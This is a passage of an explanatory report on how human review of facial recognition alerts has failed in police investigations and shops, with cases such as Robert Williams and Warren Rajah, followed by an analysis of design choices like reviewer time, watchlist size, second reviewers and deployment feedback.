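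When Reuters watched a deployment in Victoria in May 2026, the first alert came within an hour. Officers questioned a man briefly and let him go, and police later said the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. About half an hour later, two officers stopped a second man, who was handcuffed and taken into custody. The reporter, watching from the pavement, could not see how long anyone had spent comparing the faces or whether the operator had dismissed any other alerts.

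## How have human checks failed in investigations and in shops?

When an engagement officer approaches the wrong person on the street, an identity check can reveal the mistake within minutes. After a retrospective search, the mistake can last much longer, because investigators may not meet the person they have identified until after the arrest. In shops, staff receive an alert and then have to find the right person among the customers. People who sued the police or went to a newspaper reported most of the known failures, so many details are one side's account.

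### How does one false match become several pieces of evidence?

In 2018, a thief took several watches from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a still from the shop's security video through facial recognition software, which suggested an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams. A Detroit detective then put Williams's photograph in a line-up with five others. A security contractor picked him out, but she had not witnessed the theft and had seen the thief only in the same video. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

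The contractor's choice came from the same footage as the first piece of evidence, so it was not independent confirmation. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued on Williams's behalf in 2021. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the lawsuit alleged that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application. Asking Williams where he had been might have prevented the arrest, since he had posted a video while driving home from work at about the time of the theft.

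### Why is it weak evidence when a witness picks the look-alike?

A line-up is useful when the suspicion came from something other than the suspect's face. Suppose a fingerprint leads police to a man who turns out to be innocent. He probably looks no more like the thief than the other five people in the line-up do, so a witness who guesses will pick him about one time in six. Facial recognition software, however, finds people because they resemble the thief, so an innocent man it finds will probably look more like the thief than anyone else in the line-up.

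The effect on the evidence can be calculated. The odds that the suspect is guilty after a witness picks them are the odds beforehand, multiplied by this ratio:

chance of picking the suspect if guilty / chance of picking the suspect if innocent.

The figures below are invented. In both rows, the police start out thinking there is a 50% chance that they have the right person.

| How police found the suspect | Witness picks the suspect if guilty | Witness picks the suspect if innocent | Chance of guilt after the pick |
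|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Facial recognition | 60% | 45% | 57% |

The witness is equally good at recognising the thief in both rows, but the pick is much weaker evidence in the second because the witness would often have picked an innocent look-alike too. If the software's suggestion initially had only a 10% chance of being right, the pick would raise that chance to about 13%.

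A federal judge made the same point in 2025, in a lawsuit by Porcha Woodruff, another Detroit resident whom police wrongly arrested after a line-up. A witness can still add independent evidence by remembering a detail the camera missed, such as a tattoo or a voice, especially if the witness described it before seeing any photographs.

### How did three police forces come to charge the same innocent woman?

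In December 2019, an impostor withdrew money from a customer's account at a bank in Maryland. The bank's investigator circulated images from the security camera and received a reply, based on facial recognition, suggesting that the impostor was Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. Someone then compared the images with her arrest photographs and decided, without a line-up, that they matched.

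The ACLU (2026), which represents Williams, wrote to the Montgomery County police that the bank's memo did not explain who had run the search, which image they had used, how many other candidates the software had returned or who had compared the faces. One detective noticed this and wrote in an email that he was unsure how the bank had identified her and wanted separate verification, but the ACLU found no sign that anyone provided it.

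A second detective compared the bank's images with Williams's arrest photographs and told the court that this confirmed she was the suspect. He also noted that police in Oklahoma had arrested her in 2017 for writing bad cheques. The comparison confirmed only that Williams resembled the suspect, which was why the software had selected her. The magistrate had no way of knowing about the software's role, because the detective's application credited the identification to the bank's investigator and did not mention facial recognition.

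Two other Maryland counties also charged Williams based on the bank's identification. Guards at a military base in Oklahoma found the Montgomery County warrant during an ID check in June 2021, and she spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped all three cases.

Checking whether she could have been in Maryland would have been more useful than looking at her face again. The police's own records listed a job in Oklahoma and no previous contact with Maryland, and her public Facebook posts placed her in Oklahoma that December. In one of the related frauds, somebody had made out a cheque to a name unconnected with the accounts, and the ACLU found no record of anyone investigating that name.

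Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece, proposes testing such cases by setting aside the software's suggestion and asking what reliable evidence still connects the person to the crime. For Williams, the only thing left was an arrest over bad cheques in another state two years earlier.

### What did Detroit change?

Robert Williams's lawsuit ended in a settlement in 2024, which gave Detroit's police stricter rules:

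- **Before a line-up.** Detectives may not put someone in a line-up solely because the software suggested them. They need independent, reliable evidence that the person committed the crime, and a supervisor has to check it.
- **Before an arrest.** Detectives may not seek a warrant based only on the software's suggestion and a line-up that followed it.
- **Past cases.** The force had to audit earlier cases in which it had used facial recognition to obtain a warrant. The court can enforce the settlement for four years.

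These rules are more specific than the usual warning that a match is only an investigative lead. According to the ACLU, police had received that warning before most of the known wrongful arrests. An officer who has been told to find more evidence may believe that a line-up provides it. Indiana has passed a law similar to Detroit's line-up rule. The ACLU wants Montgomery County to go further and state that an investigating officer's own comparison doesn't count as independent evidence either, a requirement that would have covered Kimberlee Williams's case.

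Under Detroit's rules, detectives may be unable to proceed if the software finds the right person but the only other evidence is a witness who saw the thief's face. The city has accepted that some guilty people will avoid arrest in return for fewer arrests of look-alikes.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Detroit's detectives follow the rules. ACLU of Georgia's list of known wrongful arrests in the United States includes six after Woodruff's in February 2023, none by Detroit police. That is encouraging, but Detroit's period without a known case began more than a year before the settlement, and a list of known cases cannot show whether detectives are documenting independent evidence. The audit and a sample of recent warrant applications would be much better evidence.

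### What if officers already have reasons to doubt the match?

On 8 January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury on suspicion of a burglary committed 100 miles away, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*. Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, was at home in Southampton, and the burglary was in Milton Keynes, which he says he had never visited. Wilding and Booth's *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reported that Thames Valley Police had used software to compare footage of the burglar with custody photographs on the Police National Database.

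The human review appears to have consisted of investigators looking at the pictures. Thames Valley Police said the arrest was based on the officers' "own visual assessment" that Choudhury matched the man in the footage. The force did not mention checking where he had been.

In *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026), Choudhury's solicitor lists signs that he says the officers ignored. Choudhury lived far from the burglary and had no convictions, and his custody photograph was more than four years old. The first two are fairly weak evidence, since burglars can travel and may have no convictions. The differences between the faces should have counted for more. Choudhury says that the burglar looked about 18, with no beard, a bigger nose and lighter skin.

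The investigators were comparing the burglar with an old photograph of Choudhury, taken when he was in his early twenties, which may partly explain why they missed the difference in age.

Officers from another force, Hampshire, came to Choudhury's door at Thames Valley's request. He offered them evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary. They could not be certain it was genuine, but someone could have checked it with his employer. Instead, he spent nearly ten hours in custody waiting for Thames Valley officers to interview him. He says those officers told him they knew he wasn't the suspect after looking at the footage and his picture. If so, carefully making the same comparison beforehand could have prevented the arrest.

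Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective who trains super-recognisers, told the New Statesman that Thames Valley Police had about 40 of them and consulted none before the arrest. They would probably have done better than an average officer, though Neville has an interest in police using them.

The force apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful or involved racial profiling. In correspondence with Choudhury, it accepted that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". Both statements can be true. At certain settings, the software used for these searches had a false positive rate of 4.0% for Asian faces and 0.04% for white ones. It may have suggested Choudhury because of that bias, and the officers may then have honestly agreed. If so, their assessment did not protect him from the software's bias.

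Wilding reports in *The rise of facial recognition policing* (2026) that police forces knew about the bias but lobbied to keep using those settings because they produced more possible matches. The forces argued that the risk was small because people would make the final decision about an arrest. Yet the officer who replied to Choudhury saw no need to raise his case for wider learning within the force, since facial recognition was already under review. Choudhury is now seeking damages.

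In another British case, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man they had wrongly arrested on suspicion of stalking. The software had ranked him 32nd on its list of possible matches, so officers were almost certainly not deferring to its first choice. A long list gives a reviewer many chances to find someone who looks like the suspect.

Some American claimants allege that police concealed contrary evidence rather than just overlooking it. Robert Dillon is suing three Florida law enforcement agencies over his arrest for a crime in a city he had never visited. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), police concealed evidence that he could not have committed the crime when they obtained the warrant. If the allegation is true, a second review of the faces would not have been enough, because the magistrate also needed to see the evidence against the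 match.

### Can staff approach the wrong person after a correct alert?

In January 2026, two managers and a security guard confronted Warren Rajah while he was shopping at a Sainsbury's supermarket in south London and made him leave. The store uses Facewatch, a system that compares shoppers' faces with a watchlist of people accused of theft, aggression or other incidents. Rajah sent Facewatch a copy of his passport and a photograph, and it told him he was not on its database, The Independent reported. Sainsbury's apologised, offered him a £75 voucher and said that the technology had worked but staff had approached the wrong person. Sainsbury's also said the system had detected someone else entering the shop, according to Asian Trader.

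On this account, the system correctly matched the camera image to the watchlist, but nobody properly checked Rajah against the image in the alert. That check should have been easy, because the camera had just captured the right person in the clothes they were wearing that day. A manager holding that picture could notice a different coat without being good at matching faces.

Rajah's absence from the database does not alone clear the software, because people who trigger false alerts are not normally on the watchlist. Facewatch also said that Rajah had not triggered any alert, which would clear the software if Facewatch had compared his photograph with the face in the alert. Only the companies can check whether the face was his.

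In August, managers at Sainsbury's in East Dulwich told Matt Arnold to leave over an incident earlier that week, and the companies again said the software had correctly flagged somebody else. Arnold told reporters that on his way out he saw his own face circled in red on a monitor, according to LBC's *Sainsbury's suspends facial recognition technology at south London branch*. His account is hard to reconcile with the companies' statement unless the monitor also marked faces that had not triggered an alert.

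Sainsbury's switched the system off at that store while it investigated and retrained staff. IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Failure* reports that alerts can stay on staff devices for up to an hour, by which time the person who triggered one may have left. In November, a manager at another Sainsbury's store told Monia Indge, a former teacher, to leave, and she learned she was banned for life. According to Gazzetta.gr's *Βρετανία*, Facewatch again said that its system had flagged the right people and that human review was a necessary safeguard before any action.

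Sainsbury's tells customers that Facewatch is 99.98% accurate. IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter* explains that this figure covers two algorithms and a human verification stage, but nothing that happens after the alert reaches a shop worker. Staff could therefore repeatedly confront the wrong customer without lowering the accuracy figure. Facewatch sent retailers 297,433 alerts in the first half of 2026, so even a small rate of mistakes at this last step would affect many people.

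### What did untrained staff do with alerts at Rite Aid?

In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition without reasonable safeguards. Rite Aid had used the system in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. According to the FTC, Rite Aid did not adequately train the staff who received alerts or warn them that the software could be wrong. Staff followed customers, searched them, accused them of theft in front of others and called the police. One of the people they searched was an 11-year-old girl.

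In one incident described in the complaint, staff called the police about a Black woman after an alert matched her with a picture that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". Staff could have rejected that match without any training in face comparison. They evidently treated the alert as an instruction and looked at the picture afterwards, if at all.

Rite Aid could also have noticed a problem from the alerts themselves. Over five days, the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single watchlist image, in more than 130 stores across the country. Later software let employees report bad matches, but the FTC alleged that Rite Aid did not make sure they did so. The company disputed the allegations about facial recognition but accepted a five-year ban on using it for security.

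### What review is possible in four seconds?

Facewatch planned to start alerting police as well as shop staff in autumn 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged*. The service would notify police in an average of four seconds when the "worst offenders" triggered a match. In January, the company's average response time was nine seconds, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch retail facial recognition to notify police of repeat offender matches*. Facewatch's accuracy figure includes human review, but it is unclear whether a person would review each match before the police received it.

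Any reviewer will have very little time, perhaps two or three seconds, because the system must first capture the face, compare it with the watchlist and send the alert. In the experiments described earlier, people with so little time were less accurate and relied more on the system. A few seconds are enough to reject a match between a Black woman and a blonde white one, but probably not to notice a small scar or ask whether poor lighting produced the resemblance.

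The police would have more than four seconds to decide, because officers need time to reach the shop. A control room could use that time to compare the images and ask staff whether the person was still there. But if officers are told only that a serious offender is inside, they will have the same difficulty as the staff who approached Rajah, and they can handcuff the wrong person. Even a correct alert may give them no grounds to act. Charlie Whelton of the civil liberties group Liberty points out that someone who has shoplifted before commits no offence by entering a shop.

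### How common are these failures?

These cases can't provide a failure rate, because successful checks rarely become known. When an investigator correctly rejects a match, there is no arrest and nobody sues. British police run more than 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database, and reviewers may well dismiss many wrong suggestions.

Failures can also stay hidden. In April 2026, nearly five years after Kimberlee Williams was arrested, the ACLU described her as the fourteenth publicly known person in the US wrongfully arrested after police relied on a false match. In Britain, two solicitors told Wilding that they were working on further claims, and he notes that people may be questioned or arrested without ever learning that software had suggested them.

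The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. A lawyer is more likely to take on someone who spent months in jail than someone police released after a short conversation, so the published cases probably make the typical mistake look more serious than it is. Mistakes in shops are even easier to miss. Rajah told The Independent that people forced out of a shop automatically think they have done something wrong. Customers who feel that way may never complain.

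## Which design choices keep an alert from being treated as an instruction?

British officers who use live facial recognition work under a rule much like the American warning that a match is only a lead. The Home Office published a procedure for immigration officers at UK ports in November 2025 and updated it in February 2026. The current version says an engagement must not be an "automatic consequence" of an alert. The engagement officer makes the final decision, even when the operator favours approaching the person.

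An officer can agree with that rule and still follow nearly every alert, because the screen, the radio message, the lack of time and the supervisor's expectations may all favour approaching the person, though a force can change each of these.

### How do the written rules compare?

The Home Office also requires engagement officers to be "satisfied that there is a match" before they approach anyone. The Met's policy has the same sentence about automatic consequences, but adds that officers are generally expected to engage. For British Transport Police, an alert "should not automatically lead to engagement", but officers are "generally expected to engage" if their review and risk assessment support it. As written, these policies therefore give immigration officers the most freedom to let someone pass.

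The Home Office's documents differ on who decides whether to act on an alert. Immigration Enforcement's *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2026) describes the operator as "retaining full control and making the decision on whether to act". British Transport Police use almost the same sentence, but with "officer" in place of "operator". An engagement officer who has read the immigration policy could easily mistake the operator's message for a decision, even though the procedure requires the officer to make one.

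In the London trials, officers still made hasty stops despite reminders at every briefing. The High Court did not examine how well officers review alerts when it ruled in April, although the Metropolitan Police said in *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that the court had recognised "clear, precise and effective safeguards" in the Met's policy.

The table lists design choices that could help officers follow the rule. "Tested" means researchers have measured the choice's effect in experiments, though never with police reviewing live alerts. "Inferred" means related experiments or field observations suggest the choice would help. "Policy only" means the choice rests on official guidance or common sense.

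| Choice | Support | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Software whose errors people can see | Tested once, with few faces | A large set of test images |
| More time for each alert | Tested | More officers, and a greater risk of losing people |
| Fewer alerts | Inferred | Fewer wanted people found |
| Briefing on known weaknesses | Tested, with limited effect | Preparation before each deployment |
| "Possible match" wording | Policy only | Almost none |
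| Showing or hiding the score | Tested, with mixed results | Hiding it withholds some useful information |
| Comparing faces before seeing the score | Inferred | A few seconds |
| Giving reasons and noting differences | Inferred | Time, and some true matches rejected |
| Making "no action" as easy to record as "engage" | Policy only | More wanted people may pass |
| A separate engagement officer who compares the faces | Inferred | Time, and more true matches rejected |
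| Averaging human and machine ratings | Tested on still photographs | Time, and accuracy tests for every reviewer |
| A script that looks for evidence against the match | Policy only | Longer encounters |

### What can a force decide before a deployment?

Edakoth and colleagues argue that buyers of facial recognition software should consider whether people can spot a product's mistakes, as well as how many it makes. A police force could test this by collecting pairs of different people that each product wrongly matches, mixing them with true matches and showing the full set to its own reviewers. It would have to run the test at the threshold it plans to use, because the best product at one threshold may not be the best at another.

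The ranking of algorithms can change with the strictness of the band. In the published measures, volunteers accepted about 10% of one algorithm's false matches and 6% of another's in the loosest band, but about 17% from both in the strictest. A buyer who tested only at the loose setting would not have known that the difference disappeared at the strict one.

Such a test needs many photographs. Edakoth and colleagues compared nearly nine million pairs of images, which would produce only about nine false matches at a false match rate of one in a million. A single force would struggle to assemble enough images of people whose identities it knew, so it would make more sense for several forces to share a test or for a national laboratory to run one. The main international standards for testing biometric systems don't cover the person who reviews the match.

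**Allowing enough time.** Reviewers who have to hurry rely more on the system's answer, and the distance between the camera and the officers determines how much time they have. Suppose the software takes two seconds to raise an alert, and the operator and the engagement officer each need ten seconds to compare the faces. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second will cover about 31 metres in those 22 seconds. Officers who stand five metres behind the camera have less than four seconds before the person reaches them.

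The drawback is that officers may lose the person in the crowd. OSAC's *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), guidance from a US forensic science body, suggests sending each alert with the full video frame, which shows the person's clothes and surroundings. The force should blur the other faces in the frame.

**Limiting the number of alerts** helps keep reviewers from having to hurry through a queue. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey of how organisations manage AI, warns that when people must approve every decision, high volume turns their approval into "rubber-stamping". Immigration Enforcement tell staff not to focus so much on catching everyone on the watchlist that they can't manage the false alerts.

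Shortening the watchlist is the simplest way to reduce false alerts. Immigration Enforcement cite tests by the National Physical Laboratory at a threshold of 0.60. With 10,000 images on the watchlist, about one in 6,000 people who were not on it triggered an alert. With 1,000 images, the rate was about one in 60,000. The software recognised 89% of the listed people in both cases. These rates are based on very few false alerts, so the tenfold difference is approximate.

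In these figures, ten times as many watchlist images produced about as many extra false alerts as ten times as many people passing would. This suggests that the size of the watchlist affects the number of false alerts about as much as the number of people passing does. According to Immigration Enforcement's policy, it has less effect. The drawback of a shorter list is that the software can't find anyone the police have left off it.

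Even a good watchlist can produce more alerts than staff can handle. Under the immigration policy, the commander running the deployment reviews it every two hours, must be satisfied that there are enough officers to respond to alerts, and can suspend it. A more precise rule would be to pause the cameras whenever a second alert arrives before anyone is free to review it. Such limits will matter more as police install permanent cameras, because every hour that a camera runs will need a reviewer. The Met plans to put permanent cameras across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras*.

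**Briefing officers on known weaknesses.** The Home Office requires engagement officers to understand how the person's appearance, the software and the surroundings can cause a wrong alert. A general warning probably won't achieve much by itself, because in the experiments neither telling participants to ignore the software nor telling them about its accuracy reliably removed its influence.

Specific information might be more useful, though nobody seems to have tested it on live alerts. A briefing could tell officers that the sun will be behind the crowd after three o'clock, or how often alerts at this threshold have been correct. The Home Office asks staff who compile watchlists to consider whether a face may have changed since an old photograph. If the alert displayed the photograph's date, the reviewer could do the same.

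A note that a listed man had a brother who looked like him might have helped the officers who stopped Shaun Thompson. But police would then be recording details about a person because he looks like someone on a watchlist, which is hard to justify for every relative of everyone listed.

### What should the reviewer see first?

Immigration Enforcement use the term "Possible Match" for what the software finds, and say that a trained person then determines whether it is accurate. This is better than "match", which states a conclusion that nobody has reached yet. But none of the experiments described earlier compared the two wordings, and the benefit may not last. If 99 out of 100 possible matches are right, officers will soon read "possible" as "almost certain". A message such as "Similar face, identity not checked" would at least remind them that they still need to check the person's identity.

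The evidence on similarity scores is harder to interpret. In the experiments described earlier, people who saw scores missed fewer mismatches than people who saw only a verdict, but even random scores changed how alike faces seemed. People can also give a number too much weight in other decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which participants read the files of defendants awaiting trial. Seeing an algorithm's risk score as well did not make their decisions more accurate, and they "anchored on the number".

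A live score can also mislead for a technical reason. OSAC describe three ways for a system to choose what it shows the reviewer:

- **The first image that passes the threshold.** The alert arrives quickly, but a later image might be sharper and have a higher score.
- **The best image before the person leaves the zone of recognition.** The reviewer gets a better picture but less time to act on it.
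- **A short video around the first match.** The reviewer can see the face from more than one angle but may need longer to compare it.

With the first method, a score may be barely above the threshold only because the person was still too far away for a good picture. The reviewer could wrongly take the low score as a sign of a doubtful match.

It seems sensible to hide the score until the reviewer has compared the faces, and then show whether it was close to the threshold or well above it. The same goes for the reason the person is on the watchlist. OSAC recommend that alerts distinguish missing or vulnerable people from crime suspects, and an officer needs to know this before an approach, but it can wait until the reviewer has compared the faces.

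OSAC also recommends suppressing repeated alerts for the same person while they walk through the zone, so that operators don't receive too many at once. This may also keep an operator from treating three alerts in five seconds as three pieces of evidence when they all come from one resemblance.

### Can a reviewer judge an alert without knowing what the software decided?

A reviewer who cannot see the score still knows the software's result, because the system only sends pairs it scores as similar. To conceal the result completely, a force would have to mix in pairs that the software had rejected. The reviewer could not then assume that each pair was a match, and would see false matches often enough to stay alert to them.

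This would be difficult during a deployment. Every artificial pair would take up time that officers might need for a real alert. The images would also have to come from volunteers, because police must immediately delete the biometric data of passers-by who trigger no alert. It is more realistic in training or during a long quiet spell.

A simpler version is to have the reviewer record "same", "different" or "can't tell" before the system reveals anything else. Hua and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues had participants answer before seeing the system's result. Neither study included a group that saw the result first, so neither measured how much the order helps. Mueller and colleagues also found that people who saw only verdicts were already inclined to say "match" in their first answers, which suggests that answering first doesn't guarantee an independent judgment.

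### Should reviewers have to explain their decision?

A force could ask the reviewer to name one feature that supports the match and one that counts against it. This would make the reviewer look for differences, which people rarely do when they expect two faces to match. Edakoth and colleagues point out that people can use scars, marks and tattoos that an algorithm may not use. The six-minute training exercise drew attention to similar features.

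Neither study tested whether having to write down a reason leads to better decisions. The requirement could make decisions worse if it led reviewers to reject a true match because of a difference caused by age or lighting. Reviewers in a hurry might also write "similar features" every time. A short list of features to mark as "similar", "different" or "not visible" would take less time and leave less room for stock phrases.

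Reasons would also help an officer who later has to justify an arrest, because a match between specific features, such as the ears and a scar, is a better starting point than the fact that the system flagged the person.

Recording "engage" and recording "no action" should take the same number of steps and require the same amount of detail, and neither option should be selected in advance. If "engage" takes one tap but "no action" requires a written explanation, a busy reviewer has a reason to choose "engage". The system should also offer a "can't tell" option, like the "inconclusive" answer that forensic examiners used in Towler and colleagues' test.

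A force also has to decide what officers should do when the reviewer can't tell whether the faces match. If officers didn't approach people in doubtful cases, unlike at Romford, fewer people would be stopped by mistake, but more wanted people would be missed. A force might reasonably set a different rule for a missing child, because a short conversation does little harm and a missed match could do a great deal.

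Officers in the London trials treated early radio descriptions as orders to stop someone. Two fixed phrases, one meaning "keep her in sight" and the other "we think this is a match", would let officers follow someone without committing to an approach.

### How much does a second reviewer help?

Most British procedures already involve two people, the operator and the engagement officer. If both have to accept the match before anyone approaches the person, the officer can catch the operator's mistakes. The officer will catch fewer of them if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

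At the error rates of Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers, two reviewers whose answers are unrelated will both accept about 4% of the most convincing false matches (0.21 × 0.21). If the same resemblance always fools both of them, the figure is still 21%. Real pairs of reviewers will be somewhere in between. Let *a* be the share of matches that each reviewer accepts and *r* the correlation between their answers, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). The chance that both accept is then

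*a*² + *ra*(1 − *a*).

| Reviewers | False matches accepted | True matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 21% | 67% |
| Two, with unrelated answers (*r* = 0) | 4% | 45% |
| Two, with partly related answers (*r* = 0.5) | 13% | 56% |
| Two who always agree (*r* = 1) | 21% | 67% |

Adding a second reviewer lowers the share of both false and true matches accepted, but so does making a single reviewer stricter. On the bell-curve model used earlier, a single reviewer strict enough to accept only 4% of these false matches would accept about 32% of true ones. Two reviewers whose judgments are unrelated accept the same 4% of false matches but 45% of true ones, so the second person adds real information. If their judgments have a correlation of 0.5, the advantage almost disappears. The pair accepts 13% of false matches and 56% of true ones, while one stricter reviewer could accept 13% and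 54%. A force in that position would be paying for a second reviewer and gaining little beyond what one stricter reviewer could provide.

How much the second reviewer helps also depends on how many alerts are right. The next table shows 1,000 alerts, with two reviewers whose answers are unrelated.

| Alerts that are right | Wrong approaches avoided by the second reviewer | Correct approaches lost |
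|---|---|---|
| 470 of 1,000 | 88 | 104 |
| 990 of 1,000 | fewer than 2 | 219 |

Requiring two people to agree looks worthwhile when about half the alerts are wrong. But if 99% are right, the police would miss more than 100 correct approaches for every wrong one they avoided. Trained reviewers should accept more true matches than these volunteers did, which would lower that ratio. A force with very accurate software might do better to use a second reviewer only when the first is unsure.

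### What if the second reviewer knows the first one's answer?

A second reviewer who is told what the first decided will probably agree with the first more often, since volunteers in Howard and colleagues' experiment followed another person's answer about as readily as a computer's.

The second reviewer may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose an operator accepts an alert because the eyes and jaw look alike. The engagement officer notices the same eyes and jaw, remembers that the operator agreed, and becomes more confident. But the operator's opinion was based on those features, so it adds no new evidence for the match.

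The operator could instead send both images without a verdict and ask the engagement officer to check them. They could discuss the images once both had recorded an answer. Discussion doesn't seem to be the problem. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which pairs who discussed faces gained about as much accuracy as pairs whose separate ratings were averaged. Both people in such a pair have studied the faces, whereas an officer who hears "it's a match" over the radio may barely look.

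All this takes longer, and it works only if either person can prevent the stop, which was not the case at Romford.

### Could a force average the human and machine judgements?

A force could have the officer rate the faces separately from the software and then average the two ratings, instead of asking the officer to accept or reject the software's answer. Phillips and colleagues tested this with data from 73 people, including 27 forensic examiners and 32 students. Each had looked at 84 pairs of faces for 30 seconds per pair and rated them from 1 (sure they are the same person) to 5 (sure they are different people). In half the pairs, both faces belonged to the same person.

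The software measured how far apart each pair of faces was on its own scale. To put this on the human scale, the researchers used

*s'* = (*s* − *s*min) / (*s*max − *s*min) × (*h*max − *h*min) + *h*min,

where *s* is the software's measurement, *s*min and *s*max are its lowest and highest measurements for any pair, and *h*min and *h*max are the ends of the human scale. A pair three-quarters of the way up the software's range would get a rating of 4. If a person rated the same pair 2, the average would be 3.

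On the accuracy measure used earlier for examiners and super-recognisers, the software alone scored 94.7%. Averaging each person's ratings with the software's raised the mean score to 96.2%, but about a quarter of these combinations scored lower than the software alone, and the lowest scored 87.4%.

Averaging helped when the person and the software were about equally accurate, though on this test people could be up to 9.2 percentage points less accurate than the software and still improve the result. When the researchers averaged only within that limit and used the software alone for everyone else, the mean rose to 96.9%, and no result was worse than the software's own.

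They found the same pattern in a second test, with 184 people and 20 difficult pairs. Averaging everyone with the software gave a mean of 94.4%, below the software's own 95.8%. Averaging selectively raised the mean to 97.5%, but the best limit was 18.8 points, twice as wide as before. The researchers also chose each limit using the same data they used to measure its benefit, so a force could not simply copy either limit.

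Pairs of people followed the same rule. On the first test, pairs formed by the best method averaged 97.3%, compared with 94.6% for random pairs. A force that uses two reviewers might therefore do better to pair people of similar ability than to pair its weakest reviewer with its strongest.

This is an impressive result for a laboratory task, and it shows that someone less accurate than the software can still contribute. It would be hard to use for live alerts, for several reasons:

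- **The reviewer sees only alerts.** An average could cancel an alert, but it could not recover a wanted person who scored below the threshold. All the alerts also have high scores, so the score says less about which of them are wrong.
- **The ratings have to be independent.** A reviewer who receives an alert already knows what the software found.
- **The force has to know how accurate each reviewer is.** It would need to test them against the software on images like those from the street.
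- **It takes time.** Participants had 30 seconds for each pair and no one walking away from them.
- **An officer still has to decide.** Using the software alone in place of weak reviewers improved the averages, but the police have promised that a person will make the decision.

Averaging is better suited to retrospective searches, where several analysts could rate an image before learning its score and nobody has to act within seconds.

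### What should officers do when they approach someone?

Once an officer has approached the woman on the shopping street, they can gather new evidence, and a script can make sure they look for evidence against the match as well as for it. The officer could first compare her ears, height and any marks with the watchlist image, then explain the reason for the approach and ask who she is. If the officer has no power to detain her, the script should make clear that she doesn't have to answer. Meanwhile, a colleague could check police records, without her help, for details that would rule her out.

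Some questions are much more useful than others. In an invented example, suppose an officer thinks there is a 50% chance that the match is right.

| What the officer learns | If she is the wanted person | If she is not | Chance that the match is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| She says she is not the wanted person | 80% | 100% | 44% |
| She shows a convincing document in another name | 5% | 50% | 9% |
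| She has no document with her | 95% | 50% | 66% |

Her denial hardly changes the estimate, because a wanted person would probably deny it too. A convincing identity document changes it a great deal, but the lack of one only moderately raises the chance that she is the wanted person, because many innocent people carry no identification. The Home Office procedure states that failing to confirm one's identity is not in itself an offence and does not necessarily make someone liable to arrest.

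The script should also specify when officers should let the person go. If the officers who doubted Thompson's match had decided beforehand what evidence would be enough to release him, the encounter might have ended sooner.

No experiment has tested such a script on people misidentified by an alert. The script would lengthen some encounters, and a wanted person could use the time to invent an answer or run. If the watchlist entry warns of a weapon, officers may have to make sure they are safe before asking anything. An innocent person would then experience the most frightening part of the stop before the officers had checked the match.

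## How can operators' feedback show whether the oversight works?

Nobody has tested most of these design choices on police officers reviewing live alerts, so a force that adopts them has to find out for itself whether they work. The easiest evidence to collect is what operators and engagement officers write down during a deployment. Their records can show where the software makes mistakes, and at least one force has changed its system as a result. The records are much less useful for judging how good the reviewers are, because nobody checks the alerts that reviewers dismiss.

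### How does an alert lead to a change?

The Home Office procedure for ports sets out the process in some detail. Suppose the system raises an alert as the woman from the shopping street walks off a ferry. The operator accepts the match, but an immigration officer approaches her and finds that she is not the person the system matched her to. After the officer reports back, the operator's log contains both the confirmed false alert and the operator's decision to accept the match.

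An operator who suspects that something is wrong with the system must tell the Silver Commander, who runs the deployment and can suspend it. After the deployment, the Silver Commander must ensure that someone completes an evaluation. It should state how the Home Office measured success, whether the safeguards worked and how staff will share what they learned. At a minimum, it must include the threshold and the numbers of alerts, engagements, confirmed true and false alerts, and alerts that led to no engagement.

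The evaluation must also count the people officers engaged without an alert, and record the reasons and outcomes. This would reveal stops like those in Romford, where officers approached people who seemed to be avoiding the cameras.

According to the Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0*, staff also hold a debrief and send a deployment record to the authorising officer, typically within 31 days. That officer can then ask for changes before approving another deployment. If most false alerts involve one watchlist photograph, the remedy is a better photograph. If most come from one camera in the late afternoon, staff should move the camera. If their scores are just above the threshold, the threshold may need to be higher. A reviewer who accepts far more false matches than colleagues may need training or a different job.

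To tell these causes apart, the log has to identify the photograph, camera, score and reviewer for each alert. The Home Office's list of what the operator's log should include omits all four, as well as how long the operator looked at the images and the reasons for the decision.

The process also depends heavily on people assessing their own work. The Silver Commander is responsible for evaluating their own deployment. The Gold Commander, who has overall responsibility, may also be the authorising officer, so the same person could approve a deployment, command it and receive the report on it. Because a police force supplies the equipment and its operators, immigration staff can't fix every problem themselves.

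### What did Essex Police change?

Essex Police provide a well-documented example of feedback leading to changes. The account comes from *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), written by the detective superintendent who authorises the force's deployments. On 19 October 2024, cameras in Southend scanned 39,401 faces against a watchlist of 1,322 people and raised five alerts. One of these was the force's first recorded false alert, and it led officers to approach someone who was not on the watchlist.

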